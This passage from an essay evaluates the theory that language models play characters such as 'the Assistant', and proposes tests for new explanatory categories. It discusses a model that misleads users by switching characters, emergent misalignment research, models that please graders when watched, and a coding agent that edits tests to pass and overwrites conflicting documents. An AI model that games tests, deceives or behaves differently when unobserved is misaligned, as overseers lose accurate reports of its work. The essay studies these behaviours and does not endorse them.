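Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant need not be one consistent character and that the model can drop out of character. Both qualifications are reasonable, but defenders should say in advance when each applies.

They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the underlying model has alien goals and the Assistant is only a mask. In the "operating system" view, the model has no goals and only runs the simulation. A coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to decide between these views. The prompt, written as a user's message, said that heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water. It ended as the coin landed, before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails"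 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

A model that only predicted text shouldn't favour the outcome the Assistant would prefer, since the Assistant wasn't speaking. But a shoggoth might share the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might now affect everything the model writes. The model might also have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues accept that such observations do little to show which explanation is right.

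They also describe an intermediate possibility, a simple "router" that chooses which character speaks. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those games. If it switches, the system misleads people although neither character is dishonest, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking about the Olympics and another 2024 event in the same question. The lying Alice should answer correctly about the other event, whereas Bob should know about neither.

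### Newer tests and objections

Several studies from 2026 examine whether characters exist in a model before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions of internal activity associated with four traits early in a model's pre-training. Pushing the finished model's activity in those directions still made it express the traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion equally well in models before and after post-training, and presents this as direct support for the theory. The support seems weaker than that, because any system that predicts human writing has to track emotions, so someone who thought the Assistant was a bundle of habits would expect the same result.

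*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil a well-behaved character from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model's answers agreed with a set of written principles on 52.1% of test items, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that the model had learned the character but wasn't yet playing it, but it also fits the idea that early training just made later lessons easier to learn.

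Finding a trait inside a model doesn't show that the trait causes anything. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises an earlier account for showing that a character's pattern of activity accompanied harmful behaviour without intervening on the pattern. It distinguishes a description that fits a misbehaving model from a cause of misbehaviour that researchers can keep out of a model. It also warns that pushing against a trait at a single layer during training doesn't always stop a model from acquiring it. Two rival accounts, it notes, involve no character.

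Other results suggest that training does more than switch a model's characters or turn them up and down. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme answers when playing various characters, and that their answers varied more when researchers repeated a question. Inside one large model, the differences between characters had also shrunk to fewer dimensions. So harmful training may partly damage a model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as making a malicious one more likely. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examined how strongly a described character affects a model's choices. In one model, further training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. A theory in which one setting controls the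 strength of all characters would not account for this difference.

Critics also doubt that "selection" is the right description. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training text about the Assistant because the character didn't exist yet. Marks and colleagues can answer that a model can build a new character from familiar traits, and they cite evidence that the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional people in the space of characters. This answer seems right, but a theory that allows any mixture of traits rules out less than one that limits the model to existing characters.

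A reader responding to the essay by Marks and colleagues suggests that training may teach a model to please whoever grades it without changing its character, as a teenager learns to nod through a parent's lectures on politics. The theory's defenders could reply that the model's character has changed by becoming more ingratiating. For this to be more than a new label, they would have to predict that the model is also ingratiating when it has good reason to think nobody is grading it.

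*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already incomplete and will remain so for more advanced systems. Marks and colleagues partly agree, noting that networks have learned to play chess superbly through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. Enough post-training might therefore produce goals that belong to no character.

### Five tests for a new category

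In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. This explains nothing, because it only repeats that opium puts people to sleep. Saying that an agent is "in a test-editing state" would also explain nothing if it meant only that something makes the agent edit tests.

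A label of this kind can still become an explanation. In the early nineteenth century, chemists isolated morphine from opium. They could then detect it without observing whether it put someone to sleep, give it by itself, and compare preparations that contained different amounts of it.

A new category should do five things:

- It should predict something that the old categories miss.
- Researchers should be able to detect it by some means other than the behaviour it explains.
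- Changing it should change the behaviour in the expected way.
- People other than its inventor should be able to use it and get the same results.
- Nobody should be able to replace it with old terms without losing predictions.

This list combines standards from the philosophy of science and from research on language models, and none of the researchers discussed here proposed it as a whole. A category needn't pass every test. Astronomers accepted Neptune even though they couldn't move it, because they could use a telescope to independently check Adams and Leverrier's prediction of where it would be.

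Testing whether an intervention changes only one thing about a model also requires checking that it changed that thing. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a researcher tells a model to play someone who likes risk, and wants to know whether this changes only its attitude to risk. If its choice between two phone cases of different colours stays the same, the instruction may have been selective, or it may have had no effect. The researcher therefore also has to check that the model chooses riskier sales regions.

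Learned words allow precise interventions, and the effect of "lack" carried over to a second model, but English can replace many of these words. Quasi-beliefs are easy for anyone to use and fail the replacement test by design. The character theory makes surprising predictions and gives researchers something to look for inside a model, although they still have to show in each case that the character causes the behavior.

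### What a new word costs

The replacement test depends on how much loss we are willing to accept in return for a simpler vocabulary. One way to decide is to count bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose it takes 200 bits to define a new term, and that using it saves 5 bits in describing each case. After *n* cases the net saving is

5*n* − 200 bits.

After 40 cases, the term has saved as many bits as its definition takes up. After 10 cases, the description that uses the term is still 150 bits longer than the one without it, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the old vocabulary was simpler. After 100 cases, it is 300 bits shorter. Saving 5 bits on a case means assigning what happened a probability 2⁵, or 32, times higher, so the savings come from better predictions rather than from shorter sentences. A definition that just listed the cases would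 never produce a net saving, because it would grow with every case it covered.

English speakers can use "goal" and "habit" without defining them, because they learned those words as children. Another researcher's language might instead have short names for patterns of activity in a network. She could refer to the coding agent's unnamed state in one word, but might need 200 bits to explain what people mean by a goal. She and an English-speaking researcher would disagree about which explanation was simpler, even if they agreed about everything the agent had done.

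The disagreement matters less as evidence accumulates, because a definition's length is fixed while the number of bits it saves keeps growing. But each observation may save little. In the earlier example of a model that changes one of two conflicting documents, each move had a probability of 0.9 under the unfamiliar state and 0.6 under the goal of pleasing the user. The unfamiliar state therefore saves log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits, per job, and it would take about 342 jobs to offset a 200-bit definition. Giving the state a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 is equivalent to a penalty of only about 10 bits, which 18 jobs would offset. Researchers who demand simplicity should therefore state how large a penalty they apply to a new term, and in which vocabulary they measure it.

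### The coding agent's four explanations

The four explanations of the coding agent's edits already make different predictions about the separate test server and the price list. To pass the other tests, each explanation also needs evidence other than the edits themselves, and a change that should stop the edits if the explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Evidence apart from the edits | Change that should stop the edits |
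|---|---|---|
| Goal of passing tests | The agent finds another route when researchers block the usual one | Convince it that nothing depends on the tests |
| Habit | It carries on in familiar settings even when nothing depends on the tests | Retrain it so that such edits no longer lead to reward |
| Character who cuts corners | A direction for carelessness, extracted from stories about people, is active during unrelated work | Suppress that direction |
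| Unnamed state | The pattern of activity appears when two documents conflict and there are no tests | Suppress that pattern |

Suppressing anything inside a network may make the agent worse at its job. If it stops editing the tests, researchers should check that it can still change a file when asked. They should also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength to see whether any disturbance has the same effect.

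Goals, habits and characters are easy for other people to use, perhaps too easy, because two researchers can both say "careless" and expect different things. The unnamed state needs a written definition. A second team should be able to use it to pick out, from new records of the agent's work, the episodes in which the agent will overwrite something, without knowing what it did next. If the pattern exists in only one version of the model, the team could still test the behaviour in other versions by checking whether the agent changes whichever of two conflicting documents is easier to change.

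If the agent goes to the extra trouble of overwriting a column in the original price list, the new term is not just a technical name for laziness, since a lazy worker wouldn't do that. A critic could still explain the behavior as a desire for consistency, but only one that applies between documents, is satisfied by the easiest change, and is absent when the agent writes prose. That description makes the same predictions as the new term because it amounts to the term's definition.

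Whether to give the state its own name then depends partly on how often it matters. If documents conflict in one job out of a thousand, a new word may never be useful enough to justify learning it, even if the state is real and causes every edit. If the agent also overwrites medical records or safety logs when they disagree, developers may want a word for the state long before using the word saves them any bits.
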